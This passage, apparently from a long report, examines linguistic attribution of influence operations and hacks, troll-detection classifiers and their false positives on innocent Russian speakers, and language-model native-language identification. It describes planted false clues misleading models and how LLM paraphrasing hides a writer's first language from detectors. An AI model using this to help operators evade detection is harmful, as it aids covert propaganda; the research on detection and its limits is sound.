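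The English in these articles often resembled Russian. One headline read, "Why the Democrats collude with Ukraine?" An article about Ireland included a question about whether "the Northern Ireland's police units" were prepared for a chemical attack, and another article used the saying "there is a shard of truth in every joke", which Aleksejeva and colleagues consider a word-for-word translation of a Russian idiom. A 2016 article opened with "As is known", which is unusual in English news but ordinary in Russian (*kak izvestno*). That phrase alone would be weak evidence, because a Hindi speaker's essay made similar use of the opening "As we know".

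In that article, though, the language helped to expose a lie about which version came first. The English article described supposed biological weapons research by NATO, and the Russian versions were presented as translations of it. Aleksejeva and colleagues found so many Russian features in the English that the English text itself looked like the translation. It was probably a fake that made a Russian story appear to have an independent foreign source.

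The operators' posting habits did more than their language errors to connect the stories. They typically created an account, posted one article and abandoned the account. On 13 August 2018 a "Matt Porter" published the Johnson story on the blogging site Medium, and a "pormatt" posted it to at least six forums the same day. A Facebook account from the original list then shared a picture based on it. The operators presumably used each account only once to avoid attention, but the pattern became one of the investigators' most common clues. Language errors were less useful when a text had supposedly gone through translation software, as the investigators noted about a screenshot of a Ukrainian website. They showed in other ways that the screenshot was a forgery.

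The researchers had no access to Facebook's internal data. They cited the language errors and the political subjects of the stories as support for Facebook's conclusion that the operation came from Russia. They suspected an intelligence service because of the effort the operators put into secrecy, but could not attribute the operation to a particular Russian organisation with high confidence.

### Disputed readings: Sony, the Shadow Brokers and WannaCry

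Analysts relied most on language in three hacking cases. These were not influence operations in the usual sense, but the hackers published messages, and analysts searched them for the same kinds of clues.

After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, Argamon and other linguists at Taia Global picked out 20 phrases in the hackers' messages that are not normal English and translated them word for word into four languages. Fifteen matched Russian, nine matched Korean, and none matched Mandarin or German. They also checked five ungrammatical constructions, of which three were acceptable in Russian and one in Korean. Argamon concluded that the writers' native language could have been Korean, but that this was much less likely than Russian.

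Language Log's readers found several weaknesses in this analysis. Jongseong Park pointed out that Korean word order differs so much from English that word-for-word translation barely works, and that most of the errors he saw in Korean students' essays did not look like literal Korean. If so, counting literal matches would have favoured Russian even if a Korean had written the messages. Another reader used Google Translate to turn one of the messages into Russian and back, and the result was very close to the original. He suggested that a Korean speaker with good English could have used the same method to imitate a Russian's English. The sample was also small, at fewer than 2,000 words.

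In 2018, the U.S. Department of Justice charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over the Sony attack. Investigators had linked him to the attack through connected email and social media accounts, shared pieces of code, and internet addresses, some of them North Korean. Argamon had allowed that Russian speakers might be working for North Korea, so the charges do not strictly refute him, but anyone following the linguistic evidence would have looked in the wrong country first.

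In the Shadow Brokers case, Argamon suspected that a native English speaker had faked the errors. The hackers' broken English was perfectly spelled, and he rejected a spelling checker as the explanation because it would probably have inserted at least one correctly spelled wrong word. Idioms such as "bidding war" and "go bye bye" also made him suspicious. If he was wrong and the author was not a native speaker, Taia Global's analysis made a Slavic first language much the most likely alternative. Motherboard was asking at the time whether the hackers were the Russian government, which would fit a Slavic speaker, or a disgruntled insider at the National Security Agency (NSA), which would fit a native English speaker. It found no hard evidence either way.

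In *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier also remarks on the group's combination of bad English and American cultural references. But Guccifer 2.0's English was uneven too, excellent in some answers and awful in others. Motherboard's reporter thought he might have prepared some answers and improvised the rest. If prosecutors are right that Russian officers wrote Guccifer 2.0's messages and looked up phrases beforehand, a foreigner can produce good idioms in the middle of bad grammar. Learners are also inconsistent, which is why classifiers count how often an error occurs. Argamon may still have been right about the Shadow Brokers, but nobody can check because the author has not been confirmed.

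Software had translated most of the WannaCry ransom notes of May 2017. Flashpoint's *Linguistic Analysis of WannaCry Ransomware Messages Suggests Chinese-Speaking Authors* traces the machine translations to the English note, which contained the sentence "But you have not so enough time". When the analysts ran that note through Google Translate, the results matched the hackers' versions by 96% or more. The Chinese note was longer and had *bangzu* where it should have had *bangzhu*, "help", a slip that people make when they type Chinese by its pronunciation and that a translation program would not make. Flashpoint concluded with high confidence that the authors were fluent in Chinese. It thought someone could have planted these signs, but considered that unlikely because they were so subtle.

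Flashpoint also tried to narrow the region, with less success. It noted that the writer's word for "week", *libai*, is more common in southern China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore. On Language Log, the sinologist Victor Mair agreed, and added that many southerners pronounce *zh* as *z*, which would explain the typing slip. But a reader from Beijing reported using *libai* all the time, and one from Singapore reported avoiding it in writing. Mair then pointed out that the note's word for "software" is not the Taiwanese one.

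Flashpoint warned that the language was not enough to determine the writers' nationality. According to Colon, in *WannaCry Ransom Notes Authored by Chinese-Speakers, Experts Say*, it also did not mean to contradict the companies that had found North Korean code in the program. Some press coverage missed this distinction, including IBTimes UK's *Were WannaCry ransomware attacks the work of Chinese hackers?*, which said the culprits "may be Chinese and not North Korean". TechTarget's *Lazarus Group hacker charged in Wannacry Sony attacks* cited an FBI affidavit saying that Park, whom the US charges also linked to WannaCry, had spent three years in China working for a North Korean company. He therefore had the chance to learn good Chinese, though this does not show that he wrote the note.

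### Did the errors expose anyone?

Linguistic evidence did not settle who was responsible in any of these seven cases. It supported conclusions that rested mainly on other evidence in the IRA, Guccifer 2.0 and Secondary Infektion cases. It pointed to the wrong country in the Sony case, and it misled some journalists in the WannaCry case, although the analysts had been careful. Nobody can yet say whether the analysis of the Shadow Brokers' language was correct, and the Cyber Caliphate's Arabic has no documented role in tracing the group.

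Cheravitch describes the nearest thing to an exposure through bad English, writing that linguistic mistakes had "partly" tipped off DFRLab to a Russian operation, apparently Secondary Infektion. According to DFRLab, the investigation began with the names from Facebook. Mistakes may well have helped the team recognise further articles once it knew what to look for.

Language errors were more useful for discrediting cover stories. A few Romanians could tell within a day or two that Guccifer 2.0 probably wasn't Romanian, while the server records became public two years later. Of all the investigative work, these quick checks would be weakened most if operators could write flawless Romanian on demand.

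These seven are also limited to cases that became public and in which someone took an interest in the language. Operators who wrote good English from the start would have left no errors for Nimmo or Argamon to discuss. Conversely, a Facebook moderator may first have noticed an account because of a missing "the", and the company would have had no reason to announce it.

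## Classifiers built to find foreign trolls, and the innocent writers they flag, 2018 to 2020

In 2018 Twitter released data from 3,841 accounts it connected to the IRA, and Reddit listed 944 accounts it suspected the IRA of running. Several teams trained classifiers to tell such accounts from ordinary ones, and some took features from native language identification. A classifier might also find the next Russian operation if it recognises traces of Russian in a writer's English, but probably not if it has only learned what the IRA wrote about in 2016.

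Plain accuracy can be misleading. Three of the teams had so few trolls among their accounts that a program that called every account innocent would be right about 98% of the time or more. Researchers therefore often report precision, the share of flagged accounts that really are trolls, and recall, the share of trolls that the program flags. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

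It is high only if both are high. A program with 90% recall and 10% precision has an F1 of just 0.18.

### First language, topic or house style?

*Characterizing the Internet Research Agency's Social Media Operations* (Boyd, Spangher and colleagues, 2018) compared the English tweets of 969 IRA accounts with those of 1,078 accounts from a general archive. The researchers removed links, hashtags and retweets, then counted about 1,000 part-of-speech sequences that both groups used. A classifier separated the groups easily, but the researchers did not consider that very meaningful, since a superficial habit such as writing like a news headline would be enough to tell them apart.

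Boyd and colleagues therefore used a method called unmasking, which repeatedly removes the features that best separate two groups and then tries to separate them again. If the groups came from the same population, accuracy should soon fall to 50%. The IRA accounts remained distinguishable, which they took to suggest that the people writing them came from a region where English is not the native language.

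That goes further than the test does, because unmasking can show that two groups differ in many ways, but not why. In a follow-up comparison, the ordinary accounts used emoji and interjections five times as often as the IRA accounts and "I" and "me" twice as often, while the IRA accounts used more long words. American campaign staff might differ similarly from people chatting about their day. The IRA and ordinary accounts used articles at similar rates, although DFRLab had called misuse of "a" and "the" characteristic of many known Russian accounts. A simple count would not detect "the" used in place of "a", and Boyd and colleagues left the search for specifically Russian patterns to later work.

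Ghanem, Buscaldi and Rosso (2019), in *TexTrolls*, reported the best result for native-language features. They compared 2,023 IRA accounts with 94,643 American accounts that had tweeted about the 2016 election, so both groups at least discussed politics. Their native-language features, which were stop words (very common words such as "the" and "about"), part-of-speech tags and dependency relations, reached a macro-F1 of 0.91 on their own. Adding punctuation habits, emotional words and other cues, many of them measured separately for seven themes such as police shootings, raised it to 0.94. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for trolls and the F1 for ordinary accounts. Because nearly every account was ordinary, the second is close to 1, so a macro-F1 of 0.91 means an F1 of roughly 0.82 for the trolls.

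Some of the most informative words were "as", "about" and "because", which Ghanem and colleagues connect to an earlier finding that Russians use more prepositions in English tweets. But the classifier may partly have been telling long records from short ones, because the collection held about 910 tweets per IRA account and 21 per ordinary account. Many common words never appear in 21 tweets, though nearly all of them will appear in 910. Emotional words were useless when averaged over a whole account, but reached 0.87 when measured theme by theme. Ghanem and colleagues think this is because trolls switch emotions between themes more than other people do. The difference in tweet counts could also explain it, since an account with 21 tweets will have nothing to measure on some themes.

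Im, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2019), in *Still Out There*, used more equal amounts of text, with at most 200 tweets per account. They compared 2,286 IRA accounts with 171,291 randomly chosen American ones. They included stop words because they expected the operators' non-native English to show there, and they tested each group of features separately:

| Features | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
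| Profile, such as account age and followers | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Share of tweets in each language | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Stop words | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Behaviour, such as hashtags, links and posting rate | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| All other common words and word pairs | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Everything together | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Stop words carried some information, but topic-specific words carried far more. The hashtag "fukushima2015" appeared 12,498 times in the IRA tweets and once in the other 30 million. Two of the five most distinctive words were Russian, because some accounts set to English sometimes tweeted in Russian. The low score for stop words isn't directly comparable with the result in *TexTrolls*, since Im and colleagues did no grammatical analysis and seem to have kept retweets, which contain other people's English. Still, it gives reason to doubt that native-language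 features alone would work as well on accounts with similar amounts of text.

Addawood, Badawy and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Cues to Deception*, used 49 markers that earlier research had linked to lying, such as hedging and avoiding the word "I", to compare 1,148 trolls with 1,166,760 other users who tweeted about the election. Their best classifier had an average F1 of 82% and a recall of 88%. But its most useful features included the numbers of hashtags, retweets and tweets, and the data held about 1,070 tweets per troll and 11 per ordinary user. The trolls avoided "I", as expected, but they hedged less and used fewer emotional words than other users, where the theory predicted more of both.

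The trolls in this study also used fewer articles. Addawood and colleagues counted articles as a sign of vagueness and had expected liars to use more of them. Someone who had read DFRLab's guide would instead see the missing articles as a sign that the writers were Russian speakers. The low count could also come from tweets written in Russian, which has no articles. In 2016, 27% of the trolls' tweets were in Russian, and Addawood and colleagues do not report removing them.

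A classifier can find trolls without grammatical clues. In *Trolljäger*, Monakhov (2019) deleted all articles, pronouns, prepositions and auxiliary verbs before training a neural network to tell IRA tweets from those of the US Congress. It was right 91% of the time. He argues that troll writing is a distinct type of discourse, shaped by the need to push a message while hiding its purpose. But the network also labelled 67% of 32,804 tweets by Donald Trump as troll-like. Monakhov found this unsurprising, given Trump's provocative style. A simpler explanation is that the network had learned what congressional tweets sound like and put most other political tweets in the only other category.

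The IRA's employees may also have had writing habits that came from their job or were particular to each person. *How Many Users Are Enough?* (2019) assumes that style is consistent across troll accounts because one employee may run several, and reports that stylistic features and a training method for small samples together improved F1 by about 9% over models based on words. If one employee did run several accounts, ordinary cross-validation is too easy a test, because it keeps the test accounts out of the training data but not necessarily the people who wrote them. A program can then score well by recognising an employee whose writing was in its training data. Testing it on operators from a different Russian organisation would avoid this problem.

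### Ordinary Russians on Reddit

If a classifier has learned traces of Russian, it should wrongly flag Russians who have nothing to do with the IRA. Crothers and colleagues tested this in *Towards Ethical Content-Based Detection of Online Influence Campaigns* (2019). They used BERT, a Google language model, to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. They then trained a classifier on those numbers to distinguish sentences by Reddit's 944 suspect accounts from sentences in random comments. The classifier was right 74% of the time when given equal numbers of both.

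They then ran it on English comments by users who said they were from Russia, and by users from the United States, Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand. They assumed that none of these people worked for an influence operation, so they counted every flagged sentence as a false positive. They also trained a second version after replacing the names of people, places and organisations with neutral tags.

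| Innocent sentences | Flagged, names left in | Flagged, names masked |
|---|---|---|
| By Russian users | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| By users from English-speaking countries | 38.8% | 36.1% |
| By Russian users, with a name common in the suspect comments | 70.1% | 56.6% |
| By users from English-speaking countries, with such a name | 54.5% | 52.0% |

With names left in, the classifier flagged Russians' sentences 25 percentage points more often. Masking the names cut the difference to just under 8 points and barely reduced accuracy on the original task. So about two thirds of the extra false positives came from what Russians wrote about. "Trump", "Bitcoin" and "Russia" were among the names the suspect accounts used most.

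The remaining 8 points may come from traces of Russian, but masking names doesn't remove every difference in subject. Crothers and colleagues also didn't test Poles or Germans, so the classifier might be reacting to non-native English in general. It also wrongly flagged users from English-speaking countries at a rate of 38.8%, compared with about 27% for the random comments in the original test, a figure calculated from the published precision and recall. A false-positive rate measured on one group of innocent people can therefore be badly wrong for another.

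This lends some support to the complaint that RT and others made about Nimmo's checklist in 2018. A Russian immigrant who writes about American politics has two of the characteristics that caused this classifier's errors. Crothers and colleagues suggest adding innocent non-native writers to the training data, so that it includes English that shows traces of Russian but isn't propaganda. Im and colleagues had taken their innocent accounts from the United States, as had Ghanem and colleagues. Addawood and colleagues had excluded anyone who had retweeted a troll, which removed many of the people most likely to be mistaken for one.

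### When almost every account is innocent

Crothers (2020), in *Ethical Detection of Online Influence Campaigns Using Transformer Language Models*, points out that his tests used equal numbers of suspect and ordinary sentences, whereas on a real platform ordinary accounts vastly outnumber operators. This matters a great deal. Take an invented platform with 1,000,000 accounts, of which operators run 1,000, and an invented program that detects 90% of operators and has a false-positive rate of 5%:

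| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 1,000 | 900 |
| Innocent users | 999,000 | 49,950 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,850 |

$$\text{precision} = \frac{900}{900 + 49{,}950} \approx 1.8\%$$

Fewer than 2 in 100 flagged accounts belong to operators, despite the program's high detection rate. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. The errors may also fall unevenly. If the program flagged 10% of 10,000 innocent native Russian speakers, it would wrongly flag 1,000 people, more than the number of operators it caught.

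Published detectors can wrongly flag far fewer than 5% of ordinary accounts. The precision and recall that Im and colleagues report imply that their main classifier wrongly flagged about 0.3%. Of the accounts it flagged, 79% were trolls, partly because trolls made up more than 1% of the sample. With the same error rates and one troll per 1,000 accounts, that share would be about 21%.

Im and colleagues also tried the classifier on 39,103 accounts that had recently mentioned prominent political journalists, and it flagged 1,466 of them, or 3.7%. If the false-positive rate were still 0.3%, about 120 of the flagged accounts would be innocent. The rate may have been higher for this group, because people who write to political journalists are more political than random Americans and the classifier relied heavily on political vocabulary. If it was 3.7%, all the flagged accounts could be innocent.

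Nobody could check the flags against a list of real operators, so three trained raters judged 50 flagged and 50 unflagged accounts without knowing which were which. At least two raters leaned towards "troll" for 35 of the flagged accounts, and Im and colleagues concluded that about 70% of all flagged accounts were probably trolls. The raters had read IRA tweets for more than 12 hours to prepare, and they looked for signs such as constant political posting, vague profiles and extreme statements. They would probably have mistaken the same angry Americans for trolls as the program did.

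Feehan (2026) later reported far worse results in *Framing Influence*. He set thresholds that would catch 70% to 90% of IRA accounts from their moral, emotional and partisan language. One of his two scoring methods then flagged nearly all American politicians and politically engaged users, and more than 70% of ordinary accounts. Even when he assumed that 1% of all accounts were Russian, fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts were, so picking accounts at random would have worked at least as well. However, Feehan had trained his models to sort Americans into politicians, engaged users and random users, not to recognise Russians. His result is good evidence that IRA accounts resembled ordinary Americans in these respects, but it is little guide to how well a detector trained on the IRA's own posts would work.

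Low precision matters less if a flag only leads to further checks. In the invented example, an investigator who looks only at flagged accounts will find operators about 18 times as often as one who picks accounts at random. Suppose a second test, perhaps based on when accounts post, has the same error rates but makes mistakes unrelated to those of the first. Both tests would flag about 810 operators and 2,500 innocent users, raising precision to roughly 24%. A second test based on language would help much less, because a Russian immigrant flagged by one is likely to be flagged by the other.

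## Language models become native-language detectors, 2023 to 2026

The detectors of 2018 to 2020 had to be trained on texts whose authors' first language or employer was already known. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could identify a writer's first language without that training. In *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models*, Zhang and Salle (2023) told it that it was a forensic linguistics expert, listed the 11 possible languages, and had it label the 1,100 test essays in TOEFL11. It labelled 91.7% of them correctly. The best earlier result they cite was 89.0%, from a 2020 method that trained a separate copy of GPT-2, an older model, on each language's essays. The kind of program that can remove traces of a writer's first language from a draft can therefore also recognise them.

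Researchers call this zero-shot prompting, because the model gets instructions but no examples. GPT-3.5, the weaker model that Zhang and Salle tried, scored only 74%. It first attributed 12% of the essays to native English speakers and, when prompted to choose again, nearly always answered French.

Zhang and Salle then removed the list of languages, which is closer to an investigator's situation. GPT-4 still identified the writer's native language correctly for 86.7% of the essays. Unlike a classifier trained on TOEFL11, it could also answer "Russian". It did so for seven essays, five of them by Turkish speakers. All seven answers were wrong because TOEFL11 has no essays by Russian speakers, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have recognised one.

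Accuracy stopped improving at about 1,250 characters, or roughly 240 words. Below 100 characters, less than many tweets, the models often declined to answer.

GPT-4 could also explain its answers in words, which the older programs could not do. Some explanations were sensible, such as linking "related with reality" to Spanish, where *con* can translate as either "with" or "to". Others made no sense. For example, it attributed the misspelling "affort" for "effort" to Arabic speakers confusing "v" and "f", although the misspelling has no "v".

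### Fine-tuning, Reddit and other languages

The TOEFL11 score may be too good. Goswami, Zampieri and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Native Language Identification with Large Language Models*, suspected that GPT-4 had seen some of the essays during its original training, because it did much worse on every other collection they tried. They also fine-tuned GPT-4, which means training an existing model further on labelled examples, and compared it with an older kind of classifier that counts sequences of word classes:

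| Language of the texts | Possible first languages | Older classifier | GPT-4, prompted | GPT-4, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (TOEFL11) | 11 | 84% | 83% | 92% |
| English (Cambridge exam scripts) | 16 | 47% | 39% | 83% |
| Italian | 14 | 66% | 31% | 79% |
| Norwegian | 10 | 76% | 52% | 92% |
| Portuguese | 5 | 59% | 45% | 86% |

The English rows are weaker evidence than they seem that the test essays leaked into GPT-4's training data. The older classifier can't have memorised those essays, yet its accuracy fell almost as much as GPT-4's between TOEFL11 and the Cambridge scripts. It must have done worse partly because it had far fewer essays to train on, but the Cambridge task is also harder because it includes more languages, some of them closely related, such as Spanish and Catalan.

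For languages other than English, prompting alone did worse than the older method, and fine-tuning did much better than both. An investigator looking at suspicious posts in Norwegian would therefore still need a few hundred labelled texts or more. The Cambridge, Italian and Norwegian collections include Russian speakers, but Goswami and colleagues report only overall scores.

Fine-tuning also made small models nearly as good as GPT-4. In *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Native Language Identification*, Ng and Markov (2024) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 7B and raised its accuracy on TOEFL11 from 13.6%, not far above guessing, to 90.3%. Gemma is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Investigators can use it without sending evidence to an outside company, and an operator can use it to check whether a draft still looks Russian.

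These texts were all written by learners, but *Cross-Genre Native Language Identification with Open-Source Large Language Models*, by Nicholls and Alperin, used comments from Reddit forums where some users display a country tag beside their names. They assumed that each user's first language was the main language of that country, masked names, and joined comments into texts of about 1,200 tokens, or around 900 words. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, sorted these texts into six groups with 46.3% accuracy when prompted and 78.7% after fine-tuning on TOEFL11 essays. In 2015, Stehwien and Padó's classifier reached 57.7% when trained on TOEFL11 and tested on learners' posts on Lang-8. The tests differ, but the newer models seem to be more accurate on an unfamiliar kind of text.

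Training on Reddit and testing on essays worked even better. With five languages, the model scored 92.0% on Reddit texts and 93.8% on TOEFL11 essays. Reddit users from different countries wrote about different topics, with Germans often discussing refugees and Turks Islam, and masking names doesn't hide that. But the TOEFL11 writers all answered the same eight questions, so a model that had learned only these differences in topic would have done badly on their essays.

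Nicholls and Alperin also trained the model to tell native from non-native writers, a distinction investigators need when an account's owner claims to have grown up in Ohio. It was right 98.7% of the time on the long texts, 87.6% on 150-token Reddit texts, and 75.0% on a small set of essays cut to the same length. If the error rate on the short Reddit texts was the same for both groups, the model would misclassify about one native speaker in eight as non-native.

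The highest score in this period, reported by Acharya and colleagues, needs the most caution. They tested GPT-4o on Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese speakers using LENS, the collection of master's students' writing described earlier. Accuracy rose from 66% with prompting to 97% with fine-tuning. But there were only 53 test documents, and 35 were by Arabic speakers, so always answering "Arabic" would also have scored 66%. The 57 students had written about nine documents each, and Acharya and colleagues describe dividing the collection by document, not by student. The fine-tuned model may therefore have recognised some students rather than their first languages.

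### Linguistic structure or content?

A model can identify an essay writer as German from a mention of the *Abitur*, the German school-leaving exam, without using any evidence of German grammar. Uluslu and Schneider (2025), in *Investigating Linguistic Abilities of LLMs for Native Language Identification*, tested how much models depend on such clues. They took TOEFL11 essays by French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers and replaced most content words with a letter for the word class. They kept function words, punctuation and some all-purpose verbs, so "make products seem much better!" became "make N seem much J !".

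Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model in the same family, identified the writer's first language in 96.5% of the original essays but only 55.2% of the masked ones. Guessing would give 25%. A support vector machine trained on sequences of word classes identified it in 76.2% of the masked essays. Giving Llama 16 labelled examples in the prompt raised Llama's score only to 63.5%.

The masking removed a good deal of linguistic evidence too, so the result does not show that the model had mostly been relying on content. Misspellings, false friends and oddly chosen words disappear when a letter replaces the word. The masked text is also unlike anything people normally write, and a model may handle it badly for that reason alone.

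Fine-tuning helped separate these explanations. The 8B model scored 26.0% on masked essays before fine-tuning, which is practically guessing, and 89.2% afterwards. So the sentence structure contained most of what was needed, but the model had to learn to use it. After training on TOEFL11, it also scored 90.3% on essays from another collection, ICLE, compared with 62.1% for the support vector machine. These results don't show what an untuned model relies on in an ordinary post, though, and most people who paste a suspicious text into a chatbot will be using an untuned model.

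The model's explanations of its labels are little help. Llama 3.1 70B labelled one masked essay as German and listed a lack of articles as typical of German, although German has articles. The phrase it quoted as evidence, "i think it is an J N", also contains the article "an".

### Misleading clues and the "agentic" method

Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*, tested the reliance on content more directly by adding false clues to essays from the same four language groups. The clues were either signatures, such as "Giulia Rossi" with the address of a language school in Milan, or stereotypes, such as a remark about never drinking cappuccino in the afternoon. The models were prompted to disregard names, addresses and cultural references.

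When a misleading signature was added, Llama 3.3 70B's macro-F1 score fell from 96.5 to 24.6 out of 100. The model's explanations did not mention the signature. They often cited made-up grammar rules instead, so an investigator who read one would have thought the answer rested on linguistic evidence.

The alternative that Uluslu and colleagues propose copies the practice of forensic linguists, who may mark up a text's features before they consider who wrote it. It splits the work among several "agents", each of which is a language model with its own narrow instructions:

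1. A syntax agent reads the essay and lists errors in word order, agreement, tense and clause structure.
2. A lexical agent lists misspellings, confused words and false friends, such as "sensible" for "sensitive".
3. An idiom agent lists awkward or literally translated expressions, such as "strong rain" for "heavy rain".
4. A coordinator receives the three lists and picks one of the four languages.

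Only the coordinator knows that the aim is to identify a first language. The other agents have instructions to leave culture out of their explanations, and the coordinator is supposed to work from the lists without seeing the essay. The printed prompt for the coordinator does have a slot for a text, which sits oddly with that description, but the results suggest that the false clues did not get through. These are the scores for Llama 3.3 70B:

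| Added to the essay | Ordinary prompt | Ordinary prompt, names removed | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.5 | 96.4 | 73.7 |
| Misleading signature | 24.6 | 95.6 | 73.2 |
| Misleading stereotype | 31.0 | 28.3 | 73.1 |

Removing names eliminated the clue in the signatures but left the reference to cappuccino. The agents were hardly affected by either clue, but they were wrong about a quarter of the time even on untouched essays. The pattern was the same on a newer collection, Write & Improve, where the agents scored 62.2 on untouched essays and 58.3 on essays with a misleading stereotype.

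Some of the lost accuracy may have come from cultural clues in the genuine essays rather than from linguistic skill. Some of the loss is probably due to errors that the agents overlook. When Acharya and colleagues had GPT-4o list the errors in students' writing, it found only 11% of those that a linguist found, although most of what it flagged was correct. A short list of errors gives the coordinator little evidence, and fluent writers make fewer errors to list. The idiom agent was the most useful, scoring 70.9 on its own, compared with 62.8 for syntax and 55.5 for vocabulary.

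The ordinary prompt's weakness is serious for investigators because a covert account's invented biography is itself a misleading clue. The experiment shows that a model can base its answer on a writer's cover story even after being told to ignore it. It only swapped one foreign background for another, though, so it doesn't show that "as a proud Texan" would make a model answer "English". Planted clues could also mislead a model given the ordinary prompt. The name of the Soviet secret police's founder in Guccifer 2.0's files, for example, might lead it to answer "Russian", but the agents' instructions would exclude that clue.

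If the Shadow Brokers left out articles on purpose, the syntax agent would list those omissions just as it lists real mistakes. Argamon became suspicious because the author got the same constructions right elsewhere, but the agents are prompted to list only errors. Uluslu and colleagues leave deliberate imitation of another group's mistakes to future work. An investigator also couldn't treat disagreement between the ordinary prompt and the agents as a sign of a false flag, because the scores imply that the two disagree on at least a fifth of honest essays.

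### Scoring a text under each language, and the models of 2026

Asking a model for an answer may not be the best way to get at what it has learned. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, instead measured how well a model could predict an essay when told the writer's first language. They put a sentence in front of it, such as "An English learner whose first language is Turkish wrote the following text", and added up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token of the essay:

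$$S(\ell) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid c_\ell, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the essay's $t$-th token, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $c_\ell$ is the opening sentence with language $\ell$ filled in. They repeated this for every candidate language and chose the one with the highest total. In an invented example, if an essay scores −900 with Turkish and −903 with German, the model assigns it a probability $e^3$, or about 20, times as high with Turkish as with German. Forensic scientists express evidence as ratios of this kind, which are more informative than a label alone, but the accuracy of this one depends on how well the model has learned how Turkish and German speakers write.

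With names masked and nine candidate languages, Llama 3.1 70B reached 96.0% accuracy on TOEFL11 essays and 92.0% on Write & Improve essays. With six candidates, it reached 84.1% on transcripts of spoken English. The previous best results, all from GPT-4o according to Uluslu and colleagues, were 95.1%, 88.9% and 83.3%. The gains are small, at 14 of the 450 Write & Improve essays and two of the 270 transcripts. The method made much more difference to the 8B model, which was only about half as accurate when asked directly. The Write & Improve essays were not public when Meta released the Llama models, so the 70B model is unlikely to have scored well on them because it saw them in training. It may still have relied on what the essays were about, because a remark about cappuccino also becomes more probable after a sentence that mentions Italian.

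Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o both date from 2024. As of early December 2026, no published test seems to measure how well the year's strongest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, identify a writer's first language. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that these models can often name a text's individual author, but mainly when they have seen much of that person's writing before. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus appears to be the only 2026 model with a published first-language score. In the study of editing by Uluslu and colleagues, it correctly identified the writer's first language for 75.6% of the unedited Write & Improve essays, compared with 88.9% for GPT-4o, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at this.

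Nearly all the texts behind these scores are also older than ChatGPT. The Reddit collection dates from 2018 or earlier, and even the Write & Improve essays are from 2020 to 2022. The writers left most of their own mistakes in, but an operator can now use a language model to avoid or correct such mistakes.

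## How far rewriting removes first-language traces: the measurements of 2026

Correcting a writer's mistakes hides their first language much less than rewording the text does. In May 2026 Uluslu and colleagues compared the two on 450 essays from the Write & Improve collection, averaging 193 words each. Native speakers of nine languages wrote 50 essays per language: Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Spanish and Turkish. The researchers masked names, nationalities and non-English words, then had GPT-4o pick the writer's first language or answer "Other". They repeated the test on edited versions of each essay. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, did the fluency edits and paraphrases.

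| Version | Words that differ from a human's minimal edit | GPT-4o correct | GPT-4o's average confidence | Qwen3.6-Plus correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 13.0% | 88.9% | 92.4% | 75.6% |
| Minimal edit by a person | 0% | 85.1% | 86.9% | 65.6% |
| Minimal edit by software | 9.7% | 84.2% | 88.3% | 65.8% |
| Fluency edit | 26.3% | 64.9% | 73.5% | 44.0% |
| Paraphrase | 54.2% | 28.7% | 56.4% | 25.3% |

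Random guessing among nine languages would be right about 11% of the time. Minimal edits lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by less than five percentage points and Qwen's by about ten, so GPT-4o needed the actual errors for very few of its answers. GPT-4o's result contrasts sharply with Koppel's 2007 view that a writer's oddities are useless as evidence in edited documents, although Koppel was discussing software that relied much more on errors.

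The fluency edit lowered GPT-4o's score by another 19 points, so an operator who only wants proofreading also gets a fair amount of concealment. The paraphrase lowered it by a further 36 points, although the instruction for it contained nothing about concealment.

Some of the accuracy that remains comes from a default guess. GPT-4o often answered "Spanish" when it had little evidence, which helps explain why it was correct on 48% of the paraphrased essays by Spanish speakers. Qwen's usual default was Chinese. Uluslu and colleagues suspect that each model associates ordinary learner English with the learners most common in its training text.

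Defaulting to "Spanish" can't explain GPT-4o's overall accuracy of 28.7%, though. The collection has equal numbers of essays for each of the nine languages, so the extra correct answers on Spanish essays would be offset by errors on the others. GPT-4o got about 129 paraphrased essays right, while guessing of any kind would get about 50. Apart from Spanish, it did best on Hindi (46%) and Chinese (40%), and it averaged about 21% on the remaining six languages.

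On unedited essays, GPT-4o's average confidence was close to its accuracy. On paraphrased essays, it still gave its chosen answer an average probability of 56%, about twice its accuracy. An investigator who pasted in a post without knowing it had been rewritten could easily get a fairly confident answer of "Spanish" that was very weak evidence of the writer's first language.

### Which traces survive which edit

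In the Hindi speaker's essay quoted earlier, the fluency edit removed a construction that may have come from Hindi in the sentence about learning English. GPT-4o still answered "Hindi", so it was probably using other cues. It changed its answer only for the paraphrase, which it labelled Chinese with low confidence.

It must therefore have used clues elsewhere in the essay. These might include the repeated "As we know" and the remark that English is crucial "to live well in this world", which may translate a Hindi expression. The fluency edit left the second phrase almost untouched, while the paraphrase replaced it with "navigating the world effectively". Uluslu and colleagues didn't test which of these phrases mattered, though they could have done so by deleting them one at a time.

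The accuracy figures and the printed examples together suggest roughly this pattern:

| Kind of trace | Minimal edit | Fluency edit | Paraphrase |
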